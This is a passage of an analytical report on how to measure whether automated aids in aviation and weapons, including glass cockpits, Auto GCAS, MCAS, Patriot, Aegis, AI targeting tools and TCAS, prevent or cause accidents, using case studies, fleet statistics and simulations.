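Light aircraft allow a closer comparison because several manufacturers sold the same models first with conventional gauges and then with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace the gauges. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, compared the two versions. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2010) reports that the screens had not yet produced the safety improvement the NTSB expected.

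The NTSB study covered single-engine piston aircraft built from 2002 to 2006. AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) reports that 5,516 of these aircraft had glass cockpits and 2,848 had conventional ones, and that the two groups together had 266 accidents between 2002 and 2008, 62 of them fatal. The NTSB calculated rates per flight hour using a survey of aircraft activity in 2006 and 2007. Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?*, a critical review of the study, reports these rates and the number of accidents in each group.

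| | Conventional | Glass | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per 100 aircraft, 2002–2008 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| Fatal accidents per 100 aircraft, 2002–2008 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 3.77 | 3.71 | 0.98 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–2007 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 2.4 |

Aircraft with glass cockpits therefore look twice as safe, equally safe or more than twice as dangerous, depending on the measure. Hours flown are a better measure of exposure than the number of aircraft, because aircraft that aren't flown can't crash. But the hours came from a survey that only 33% of owners of glass-cockpit aircraft and 25% of owners of conventional aircraft answered. If people who fly a lot were more likely to reply, the survey overstated the hours and made the accident rates per hour too low, perhaps more for one group than for the other. The NTSB also warned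 that the fatal accident rates were based on small numbers.

The two groups used their aircraft differently. Flying schools favoured conventional aircraft, which flew more hours a year but made shorter flights and spent less time in cloud or poor visibility. More of their accidents happened during take-off and landing, when an aircraft is slow and people usually survive. Owners of glass aircraft flew fewer hours but made longer trips, more often on instruments. Accidents in such conditions are much more likely to be fatal. The glass pilots who had accidents were also older and more experienced, and more of them held an instrument rating, which should have made them safer.

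Differences in use could explain the whole gap in fatal accident rates. Suppose that, with either display, instructional flights have 0.2 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours and trips have 1.4. If the conventional group spends 20% of its hours on trips and the rest on instruction, its overall rate will be 0.44. If the glass group spends 70% of its hours on trips, its rate will be 1.04. These are almost the same rates that the NTSB found.

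According to AeroSafety World, the glass group had a higher fatal accident rate even among personal and business flights, and in both good and bad weather. This counts against the idea that flight purpose or weather alone explains the difference, but risk also varies within these categories, because a personal flight can be a short trip on a clear afternoon or a night flight over mountains. About 16% of the glass group's accidents were collisions with terrain, compared with 8% for the conventional group. A better display should help prevent such collisions, but long trips in cloud tend to produce them.

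Correcting for weather may be wrong. If the people who bought glass cockpits were those who already flew in cloud, weather is a confounder and the analysis should correct for it. But some owners may have flown in cloud because the new display gave them the confidence to. The extra accidents would then be an effect of the display, and comparing only flights in the same weather would hide them. The study's data cannot separate these two explanations because they don't include how the same pilots flew before they had the displays.

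### Comparing like with like

An earlier comparison by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), a US pilots' organisation, was misleading because it set aircraft with the new technology against all light aircraft, many of which are old. AOPA's *Report shows glass-cockpit aircraft offer safety benefits* says the aircraft with the new technology had fewer accidents. Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* puts the accident rate for the whole fleet in 2007 at 6.47 per 100,000 hours. Both groups in the NTSB study were below 4, including the one with conventional gauges, so the advantage seems to have come from flying a new aircraft rather than from the screens.

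AOPA later studied accidents from 2001 to 2010 more carefully. In *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, Kenny points out that the mix of models changed at the same time as the displays. Cirrus and Columbia introduced fast new designs and soon sold nearly all of them with glass cockpits, while most conventional aircraft were older designs from Cessna, Piper and others. The two groups the NTSB had compared contained the same models, but in different proportions.

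Kenny therefore divided the aircraft into groups. He measured exposure in aircraft-years because flight hours were not available for individual models. The rates below are calculated from his counts, because one of his printed rates does not match them.

| Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft-years | Conventional | Glass |
|---|---|---|
| Cessna 172 and Piper PA-28 (common trainers) | 0.90 (31 accidents) | 0.59 (4) |
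| Older designs with 200 horsepower or more | 1.19 (60) | 0.75 (12) |
| Cirrus and Columbia | 1.93 (6) | 1.80 (43) |
| All together | 1.10 (97) | 1.27 (59) |

The glass aircraft have the lower rate in every group but the higher rate overall, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. It arises here because Cirrus and Columbia aircraft, which have the most fatal accidents for their time in service, make up 51% of the glass fleet's aircraft-years and only 4% of the conventional fleet's.

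Standardisation removes this effect by giving both fleets the same mix. If the conventional aircraft in each group had had fatal accidents at the same rate as the glass-cockpit aircraft, they would have had about 64 instead of 97, a risk ratio of 0.66 (95% interval about 0.4 to 1.1). Glass cockpits may therefore prevent a substantial share of fatal accidents in aircraft of the same type, or none. Kenny concluded that direct comparisons show little evidence of a difference in either direction.

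Kenny did find more accidents during take-offs, landings and go-arounds (abandoned landings) with glass cockpits in all three groups. The increase ranged from 12% in the trainers to 96% in Cirrus and Columbia aircraft, where the figure for conventional cockpits is based on only three accidents. He thinks the pattern is consistent enough to be real, and suggests that pilots may have trouble reading speed and height from moving tapes instead of needles, may look at the screen too much, or may be new to it. With the same standardisation as before, the increase is 16% (a ratio of 1.16, with an interval of 0.9 to 1.5), so it could be due to chance. If both findings are real, the screens replace some fatal accidents with minor ones, and a count of all accidents would not show this benefit.

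The study has other weaknesses. It counts aircraft as conventional even if their owners replaced the gauges with screens, and it includes aircraft that left the country. AOPA's *Report compares glass, analog panel safety* carries a note that AOPA has removed the report and has not set a date for republishing it, but gives no reason. The report covers displays from 2010 or earlier, before features such as computer-drawn views of the terrain had much of a record.

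An analyst could refine the comparison by matching each aircraft that has a glass cockpit with a conventional one of the same model and age, based at a similar airport and flown by a pilot with similar qualifications. The analyst would then compare the accident rates of the two matched groups. The matching should use facts from before the owner bought the aircraft, such as how often the owner flew in cloud, because matching on later behaviour could remove part of the effect under study, as in the weather example above.

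An equivalent study of airliners would compare generation 3 and generation 4 jets that the same airline flies on the same routes in the same years. This would address most of the objections to Airbus's figures, but very few of the about 24 fatal accidents worldwide would remain after matching, so analysts would probably have to use less serious events. Matching also fails where no counterpart exists. For example, 97% of the Cirrus SR22s in Kenny's data had glass cockpits from the factory. Matching also can't adjust for unrecorded factors, such as how cautious an owner is.

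### Terrain warnings and difference-in-differences

When a regulator makes equipment compulsory, it removes one source of confounding, because owners no longer choose whether to have it. Terrain warning systems are a good example. Early systems gave very little notice. In Charles Williams's account of a 1955 airliner crash in New Mexico, which AeroSafety World reviewed in the same issue, the warning bell rang when the cliff was just beyond the wing tip. A modern terrain awareness and warning system compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground, so it can warn the crew about a mountain still some distance ahead.

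Airbus reports that the share of flights with both this system and a flight management computer grew from 68% to 99% over the last 20 years, while fatal controlled flight into terrain fell by 94%. The spread of the equipment does not fully account for the fall. If the equipment prevents 87% of these accidents, which is Airbus's figure for generation 3 compared with generation 2, going from 68% to 99% would cut the accident rate by about two thirds. Part of the gap arises because Airbus averages accidents over the previous ten years, and fewer aircraft had the equipment in the decade before 2005. Luck may also have helped, since the latest rate corresponds to only about two accidents in ten years. Better training and navigation probably contributed too, and their effect would be wrongly attributed to the warnings in a simple before-and-after comparison.

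Difference-in-differences is meant to subtract the effect of these other improvements. It uses the change in a second group of aircraft, which the rule does not cover, to estimate what would have happened to the first group without the rule. In 2000 the FAA required terrain awareness and warning systems on turbine-powered aeroplanes with six or more passenger seats, with a deadline of March 2005 for aircraft already in service. Piston aircraft and smaller turbine aircraft were exempt, which created the second group.

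Here is an invented example, with 40 million flights by the covered fleet in each period and 10 million by the exempt fleet:

| Terrain accidents (rate per million flights) | Before the rule | After the rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered fleet | 20 (0.5) | 4 (0.1) | 0.2 |
| Exempt fleet | 20 (2.0) | 12 (1.2) | 0.6 |

The covered fleet's accident rate fell by 80%, from 0.5 to 0.1. The exempt fleet's rate fell by 40% without the equipment, so the analyst assumes that the covered fleet's rate would also have fallen by 40% without it, to 0.3. The estimated risk ratio is therefore 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33, meaning that the equipment prevented an estimated two thirds of the accidents that would otherwise have occurred.

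The calculation assumes that both fleets would have followed the same trend without the rule, and the result depends on whether that trend is measured as a percentage or an amount. The exempt fleet's rate fell by 0.8 accidents per million flights and the covered fleet's by only 0.4. Subtracting these amounts would suggest that the equipment increased accidents by 0.4 per million flights. That makes no sense, because the covered fleet's rate started at 0.5 and could not have fallen by 0.8. Percentages are usually the better choice when the starting rates are so different.

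Analysts can test the assumption by checking whether the two fleets followed similar trends for several years before the rule. They can also look at accidents that terrain warnings cannot affect, such as those caused by engine failure. If those also fell faster in the covered fleet, something other than the warnings was making that fleet safer.

A real mandate is harder to evaluate than the example. Some airlines install equipment years before the deadline, so the "before" period already includes part of the benefit. Others retire an old jet instead of paying to equip it, and the fleet gets safer because its least safe aircraft are gone. The exempt group in the US is mostly private and small commercial aircraft, whose pilots did not receive the same training as airline crews over those years.

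The method also uses four accident counts instead of two, which makes the estimate less certain. In the example, the standard error of the log risk ratio is √(1/20 + 1/4 + 1/20 + 1/12) = 0.66, which gives a 95% interval of 0.09 to 1.2 for the risk ratio. This interval includes 1, so after the correction for other improvements, even a fall from 20 accidents to 4 is consistent with the equipment having no effect.

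## Single cases: recorded saves and accidents the aid caused

The details of a single case can sometimes show that an aid saved a particular flight, which fleet statistics cannot do. If an aircraft was seconds from the ground when its computer pulled it up, and the recordings show that the pilot was doing nothing, it is fairly clear that the aircraft would have crashed without the computer. Investigators can reason in the same way about accidents that an aid may have caused.

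### A system that takes over from the pilot

In September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Fighter pilots can become disoriented in cloud, concentrate too long on a target, or faint in a hard turn because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. The developers' paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, counts a crash as controlled flight into terrain even if disorientation impaired the pilot, so the military category is wider than the one Airbus uses.

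Air & Space Forces Magazine explains the method through an interview with Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on the map, and the computer scans ahead for the highest points. The computer also keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it started to recover now. When that path is about to touch the terrain, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot. Engineers wrote all of these rules, so Auto GCAS is not an AI component in the sense used here.

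The system takes over only when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. A pilot who is diving on purpose will normally have pulled up by then. The designers chose this timing based on tests in which pilots dived at the ground from many angles and did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Just before the takeover, arrows converge on the pilot's display and a warning sounds.

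*Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the pilot can end the recovery at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, test pilots could at first override the autopilot by moving the stick. A wrong input lasting only 0.3 seconds could then make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height, so the engineers locked out the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, and can switch the system off with a paddle on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

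Before Auto GCAS, the Air Force had tried six warning-only systems on the F-16. Burns says the accident rate per flight hour did not change. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and the systems often sounded so early that conscious pilots ignored them or turned them off.

### How the Air Force credits a save

*In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) gives the timeline of an incident over Arizona in May 2016. A trainee lost consciousness at 17,000 feet during a mock dogfight, with the afterburner on, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. At 10,800 feet, with the jet losing about 1,000 feet a second, his instructor called for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over just under two seconds later, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots.

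The instructor did not know at first whether the system or the student had pulled the jet up. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that they worked it out after landing from a recording of the pilot's head-up display, which shows flight data in front of the windscreen. The Air Force Safety Center reviews each possible save. A spokesman for the centre said the process considered all available data, according to a 2020 Asia Times article that cited Military.com. A review could take up to three months.

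The recording shows what happened, but the reviewers also have to judge what would have happened without the system. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) includes the trainee's account. He woke to his instructor's calls, was confused for about a second, saw the ground and pulled. By then the system had begun to roll the jet upright. Without it, he might still have woken and pulled, but probably too late. The system starts with less than a second to spare, and his confusion would have used that up. His best chance would have been to pull much harder than the 5 g that the computer assumes.

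Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. In *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, the company credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots (one jet had two people on board). The head of its Israeli branch said the system had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get it, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

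These figures leave out the F-22. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three F-22 incidents. The Air Force Safety Center and the F-22 programme office count all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one, following a Department of Defense safety office's review of mishap reports and pilot interviews.

The two reviews could differ because the F-22 has a simpler system. The pilot sets a minimum altitude before the flight, and the computer treats it as the ground. A recovery therefore shows that the jet was about to descend below that altitude, which may be well above the surface. The F-22 also stored too little data for Lockheed Martin to run the analysis it uses for F-16s.

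In one of the disputed incidents, in 2016, an F-22 was descending towards the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet per minute. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, ten seconds from the water at that rate of descent, and the pilot recovered without the computer taking over. The Safety Center concluded that without the alert he would probably have gone below his 1,000-foot floor or hit the sea. Only hitting the sea would have been an accident, so the conclusion does not show that the alert prevented one.

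### Counting too many and too few

A tally of saves is too high if it includes pilots who would have recovered anyway. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports a case from Taiwan, whose F-16Vs do not yet have Auto GCAS. In December 2025 a pilot blacked out and his jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. His wingman called him repeatedly until he woke, pulled up and flew home. If an automatic recovery had started a moment before he woke, the flight would have looked like a save.

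The first F-16 save is uncertain for a similar reason. The pilot was conscious, and when the system took over during a diving gun attack, he joined in and pulled 7 g. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the bottom of the dive at 1,680 feet above the ground in one passage and at just over 500 feet in another. The first figure would have left him much more room to recover by himself. But the computer's takeover may have alerted him, in which case the system did save his life.

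Even a genuine save of an aircraft does not always save a pilot's life, because some pilots would have ejected. Fabara reports 34 F-16 ground collisions between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. At that rate, 12 collisions would have killed eight or nine people, not 13.

The tally would also be too high if the system made pilots less careful. A pilot who trusts it might dive lower, get into trouble and be rescued. Reviewers would correctly conclude that the jet was about to crash, but they could not tell from that flight alone whether the pilot would have flown so low without the system.

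Other prevented accidents are never counted. If a pilot sees the converging arrows and pulls up in time, there is no automatic recovery to investigate, and the pilot may not report the event. Lockheed Martin's count also excludes the F-22 pilot who responded to an alert, although warnings are part of the system.

Most automatic recoveries are not saves. A member of a squadron that tests F-16s told Jaros that the squadron had three unnecessary recoveries in 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, 600 jets each flying 200 hours a year would have 360 unnecessary recoveries a year, compared with one or two credited saves. The squadron's flying is hardly typical, but the comparison shows why the number of activations is a poor measure of accidents prevented.

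Unnecessary recoveries can also be dangerous, because a sudden pull-up could send a jet into another one flying above it. This is one reason the laboratory has worked on a combined system that also tracks nearby aircraft. The designers made doing no harm the system's first requirement, ahead of preventing collisions.

### Checking the claims against the accident rate

The Air Force Research Laboratory states that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from controlled flight into terrain and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system would prevent 73.5% of all F-16 fatalities.

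The 98% looks like a forecast, because Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the same figure before the system entered service, as a reduction officials hoped for. According to Shapiro, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in tests without a failure, which is good evidence that the manoeuvre works in planned dives. But the record in service is too short to confirm the figure. If the system had faced 12 real emergencies and succeeded in all of them, the 95% lower bound on its success rate would be 78%. Raising that bound to 98% would take about 150 successes in a row.

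The forecast also covers only aircraft in which the system is fitted, working and switched on. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in early 2026, a former instructor warned against blaming the missing Auto GCAS, which he said would not have worked either if the aircraft's mission computer had failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in 2018 an F-16 pilot of the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force display team, fainted during a manoeuvre and died when his jet hit the desert. A count of ground collisions would include such a crash, but a count of saves would not.

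The saves credited to Auto GCAS roughly match the number of ground collisions that the equipped F-16s would have had at the 1992 to 2004 rate. The 34 collisions in that period average 2.6 a year. About two thirds of F-16s had Auto GCAS by 2022, according to Popular Science, and two thirds of the old rate is 1.7 a year. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted ten saved F-16s by July 2020, less than six years after the system entered service, which is also 1.7 a year.

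The match is partly luck, because with ten events the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 a year, and the calculation ignores changes in how many hours the F-16s flew. Lockheed Martin's total has risen by only two since July 2020. Emergencies may have become rarer, or the company may be slow to update its figure. A laboratory expert said that the system had "essentially solved" ground collisions on the newer F-16s that carry it. If that is right, the fall in collisions and the credited saves together are much stronger evidence that the system prevents crashes than either would be alone.

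A proper comparison would divide ground collisions by flying hours for equipped and unequipped F-16s in the same years. The Air Force halted Auto GCAS in the 1990s because of a study of past accidents. Pete Mapes, a military doctor and pilot, reviewed the study in 2003 and found that it did not account for flying hours. He told Shapiro that adding them showed that most deaths in fighters occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

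### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, 189 on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and 157 on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both involved the rule-based Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward on the wing, and these tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

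On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS acted as if the aircraft was close to a stall and pushed the nose down. The captain used the switches on his control column to raise it again, but after a short pause MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct as strongly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

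In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's transport safety committee named nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its absence from the pilots' manuals, and the badly calibrated replacement sensor. The committee also criticised how the airline had recorded earlier faults and how the two pilots had worked together.

The same aircraft had flown the evening before with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too, but the crew, who had a third pilot with them in the cockpit, cut electrical power to the tail's motor. They then adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely. Because the aircraft and the sensor fault were the same, the earlier flight is about as close as one can get, with a real accident, to seeing what would have happened if MCAS had been unable to act.

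On the Ethiopian flight, the sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off. The crew also cut power to the motor that moves the tail's stabiliser, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move it by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

Ethiopia's investigators concluded in 2022 that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had contributed to the crash, but objected that the report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed; the NTSB thought an object, probably a bird, had struck it.

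MCAS almost certainly induced both crashes. Without MCAS, the faulty sensor would still have set off a stall warning and made the speed readings disagree, but it would not have moved the tail. Whether a better crew would have saved the aircraft is a separate question, because an induced accident can have other causes as well.

In these crashes the aid was wrong, and the crews were right to fight it. Boeing's revised version compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot overpower the pilot. The investigations did not establish how many stalls MCAS had prevented. The number is probably very small, because airliners seldom fly in the conditions MCAS was built for, but the crash reports cannot confirm that.

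### Patriot missiles in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks flying objects, classifies them by rules and recommends which to shoot down. It can also fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it, from its descent, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot unit sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft should answer, and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen.

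A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, and the Patriot unit lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The board also found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

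On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In both cases the aid was wrong and the crew did not catch the error. The Army would not have left its troops undefended, so a more useful comparison than having no Patriot unit is the same unit with a stricter classification rule, or with a crew that had to confirm each target by other means. The Tornado would probably have survived under either arrangement, but the unit would have reacted more slowly to real missiles.

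In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It judged the system a substantial success against ballistic missiles, with eight of nine engagements confirmed as successes and the ninth a probable one. The Board also noted that with about 41,000 coalition sorties and 60 Patriot units, there were potentially millions of occasions on which a unit could misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny error rate could therefore produce some shootdowns.

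Nobody knows how many people the nine intercepted missiles would have killed, and many of the missiles would probably have caused little harm. But in 1991 a single Iraqi missile that a Patriot unit failed to engage killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. Preventing one such hit would save more people than the three killed in the 2003 shootdowns, so those deaths do not show that Patriot killed more people than it saved.

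### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew took it for an F-14 fighter about to attack them and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship carried Aegis, a rule-based combat system that combines radar tracks and displays them to the crew. Aegis measured the Airbus correctly, and its recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. But men in the control room reported the plane descending towards the ship and picking up speed. One operator also reported a military code. He had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up a reply from another aircraft.

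Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data. The investigation did not recommend disciplining the captain, who had received no answer to several radio warnings and had only minutes to decide. But the design had a weakness in that the large screens did not show altitude. Operators had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

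Of these cases, this is the clearest example of people misreading an aid's correct output. Aegis would have scored perfectly on a test of its radar's accuracy, but that test would not have covered the step that failed, which was getting the correct altitude from the screen to the captain.

It is much less clear whether the accident would have happened without Aegis. A ship with an older system might have had no usable altitude reading, and its captain might have fired sooner, or he might have been less sure what he was looking at and held back. The frigate USS Sides was nearby without Aegis, and its captain, David Carlson, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. That suggests a crew could reach the right answer with simpler equipment. But the Sides was not in a gunfight, so the difference may have come from the situation rather than the equipment.

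### AI targeting aids

Patriot and Aegis follow rules, but armed forces now also use AI components to find targets. Much less is known about the effects of these components. Nobody has published recordings of a strike that used them, as investigators did for the 737 MAX crashes and the Vincennes shootdown.

The most detailed allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on a system called Lavender, which rated how likely people were to belong to armed groups. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army had approved its use after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike. The officers also described rules that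 allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law. Later in 2024, Human Rights Watch argued that such tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations and risk increasing civilian harm.

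The United States has confirmed more about its use of AI. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg computer vision had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. She said people checked every recommendation. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers in one unit could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, the military's AI system. These figures compare soldiers with Maven, so they don't show how well soldiers do with its help.

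The evidence shows that militaries use AI to help select targets, and that many civilians have died in a war in which one of them used such tools. It does not show how many of those deaths the tools caused or prevented. Even if Lavender was wrong about a tenth of 37,000 people, it did not necessarily cause 3,700 wrongful strikes, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and analysts working without the system would also have made mistakes.

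Calculating a rate would require at least the number of strikes, the number of civilians killed in each, and the number of recommendations people rejected, all of which militaries keep secret. Rejections matter because the share of strikes that hit the wrong target depends on them as well as on the system's accuracy. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. If reviewers approve them all, 10% of strikes hit the wrong target. If they reject half of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, 50 of 950 strikes do, or 5.3%.

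The third is the comparator, meaning how many strikes there would be, and how often they would kill civilians, if analysts chose targets without the system. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI-assisted unit produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. Faster target selection can raise the number of deaths even if each strike becomes more accurate.

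Suppose that without an aid an army carries out 200 strikes, and 30 of them kill civilians. With the aid it carries out 1,000, and 100 kill civilians. The risk per strike falls from 15% to 10%, a risk ratio of 0.67, but the number of strikes that kill civilians more than triples. Militaries tend to defend these systems by their precision, while critics often point to the scale of the bombing, and in this example both would be right. Which figure matters depends on whether the army would otherwise have made the extra strikes by some other method, and on what those strikes achieved.

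### From cases to an average effect

One well-documented case can prove that a type of harm or benefit exists, whereas a fleet comparison might need decades of flights. The case can also show the mechanism in enough detail for engineers to fix it, as Boeing did with MCAS.

Single cases cannot be used to estimate an aid's average effect, because saves and induced accidents are recorded differently. The law requires an investigation when an airliner crashes, but a save is recorded only if somebody notices it, reports it and persuades a reviewer. The organisations that announce saves often built or bought the system. Subtracting one count from the other would mostly measure these differences in reporting.

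Cases can still indicate whether an aid helps or harms when almost all the evidence is on one side. Even if reviewers were wrong about half of the F-16 saves, Auto GCAS would have prevented about six crashes, and the Air Force has not publicly attributed any crash to it, so its net effect is very probably positive. The evidence that MCAS did more harm than good is just as strong. Patriot is harder to judge because it has both intercepted missiles and shot down friendly aircraft, and its net effect depends on what those nine missiles would have hit.

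## Simulated encounters: the same flights run with and without collision avoidance

Reviewers of a possible F-16 save have to judge what would have happened without the aid, but a simulation can run the same flight with and without collision avoidance. Researchers have done this for decades with TCAS II, a rule-based system, because mid-air collisions are too rare for accident counts to show its effect. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet transports at about one per 100 million flight hours.

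### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS gives a traffic advisory 20 to 48 seconds before a predicted collision, depending on altitude, and a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before it. To choose the resolution advisory, the computer projects a climb and a descent for its own aircraft, assuming the other aircraft continues in a straight line. In each projection, the pilot takes 5 seconds to react, then the aircraft accelerates vertically at 0.25 g until it is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The computer picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, then the smallest change in vertical speed that still leaves enough distance.

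The advice therefore works best when the pilot reacts on time and the intruder does not manoeuvre. A simulation can test what happens when either assumption is wrong.

### From radar tracks to a risk ratio

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works largely for the US government, built a model of American air traffic from nine months of radar data covering 24 million flight hours. Software searched the tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close enough for TCAS to be relevant, and found 393,077 encounters. The researchers estimated how often each altitude, speed, climb rate, turn rate and crossing angle occurred, and which values tended to occur together. Random draws from this "encounter model" produce new encounters that resemble the real ones. Each covers about a minute around the moment when the aircraft are closest.

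The simulator runs every encounter from the same starting conditions with and without TCAS. In the run without it, both aircraft follow the paths generated by the model. In the run with it, the simulator runs a manufacturer's TCAS software, adds realistic errors to the measurements, and moves the aircraft according to a simulated pilot's responses. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratios below are for near mid-air collisions, not accidents.

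Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) drew 500,000 encounters from the model for *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*. Only about 0.3% of encounters lead to a near collision without TCAS, so a plain random sample of that size would contain about 1,550 near collisions without TCAS and perhaps 25 with it. A count of 25 has a relative error of about 20%. The researchers reduced this error with importance sampling, which draws dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and gives each one less weight in the result.

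### Prevented, unresolved and induced

The simulator produces both outcomes of every encounter, so researchers can count prevented and induced near collisions separately, which no real experiment allows. Espindle and colleagues call a near collision "unresolved" if it happens with and without TCAS, and "induced" if it happens only with TCAS. Their results for version 7.1, converted here into counts per million encounters, are:

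| Per million encounters between two TCAS aircraft | Both crews follow the advisory | One crew ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions without TCAS | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Prevented | 3,060 | 2,934 |
| Unresolved | 40 | 166 |
| Induced | 10 | 132 |
| Risk ratio | 1.59% | 9.61% |

When both crews comply, TCAS prevents about 300 near collisions for each one it induces, but this falls to 22 when one crew does nothing. The near collisions it fails to prevent then increase fourfold, and those it induces increase about fourteenfold, because the crew that complies may be moving into the other's path.

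Against an intruder without TCAS, the risk ratio is 12.29%. The intruder receives no advisory and may climb or descend at a bad moment. With the previous version of TCAS, 7.0, the ratio was 10.81% when the intruder flew level and 16.10% when it did not.

A third aircraft makes collision avoidance harder, because a manoeuvre that avoids one intruder can lead towards another. *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith, 2009) simulated a TCAS aircraft meeting two intruders without TCAS, and compared these runs with the same encounters without the third aircraft. Adding the third aircraft raised unresolved near collisions from 316 to 700 and induced ones from 203 to 1,055. Part of the increase is unavoidable, because the TCAS aircraft could collide with either intruder.

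The risk ratio with two intruders was 13.3%. It would have been 2.7% if TCAS could have dealt with each intruder separately, and 72% if it had responded to only one of them. The raw counts would give a ratio of about 4%, so the published figure probably weights encounters by how common they are. Only about 1% of the encounters in the radar data involved more than two aircraft.

### One ratio for a mixture of encounters

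All these ratios are for encounters in which at least one crew does exactly what TCAS advises. A more realistic estimate has to include encounters in which nobody responds, where TCAS changes nothing and the ratio is 100%.

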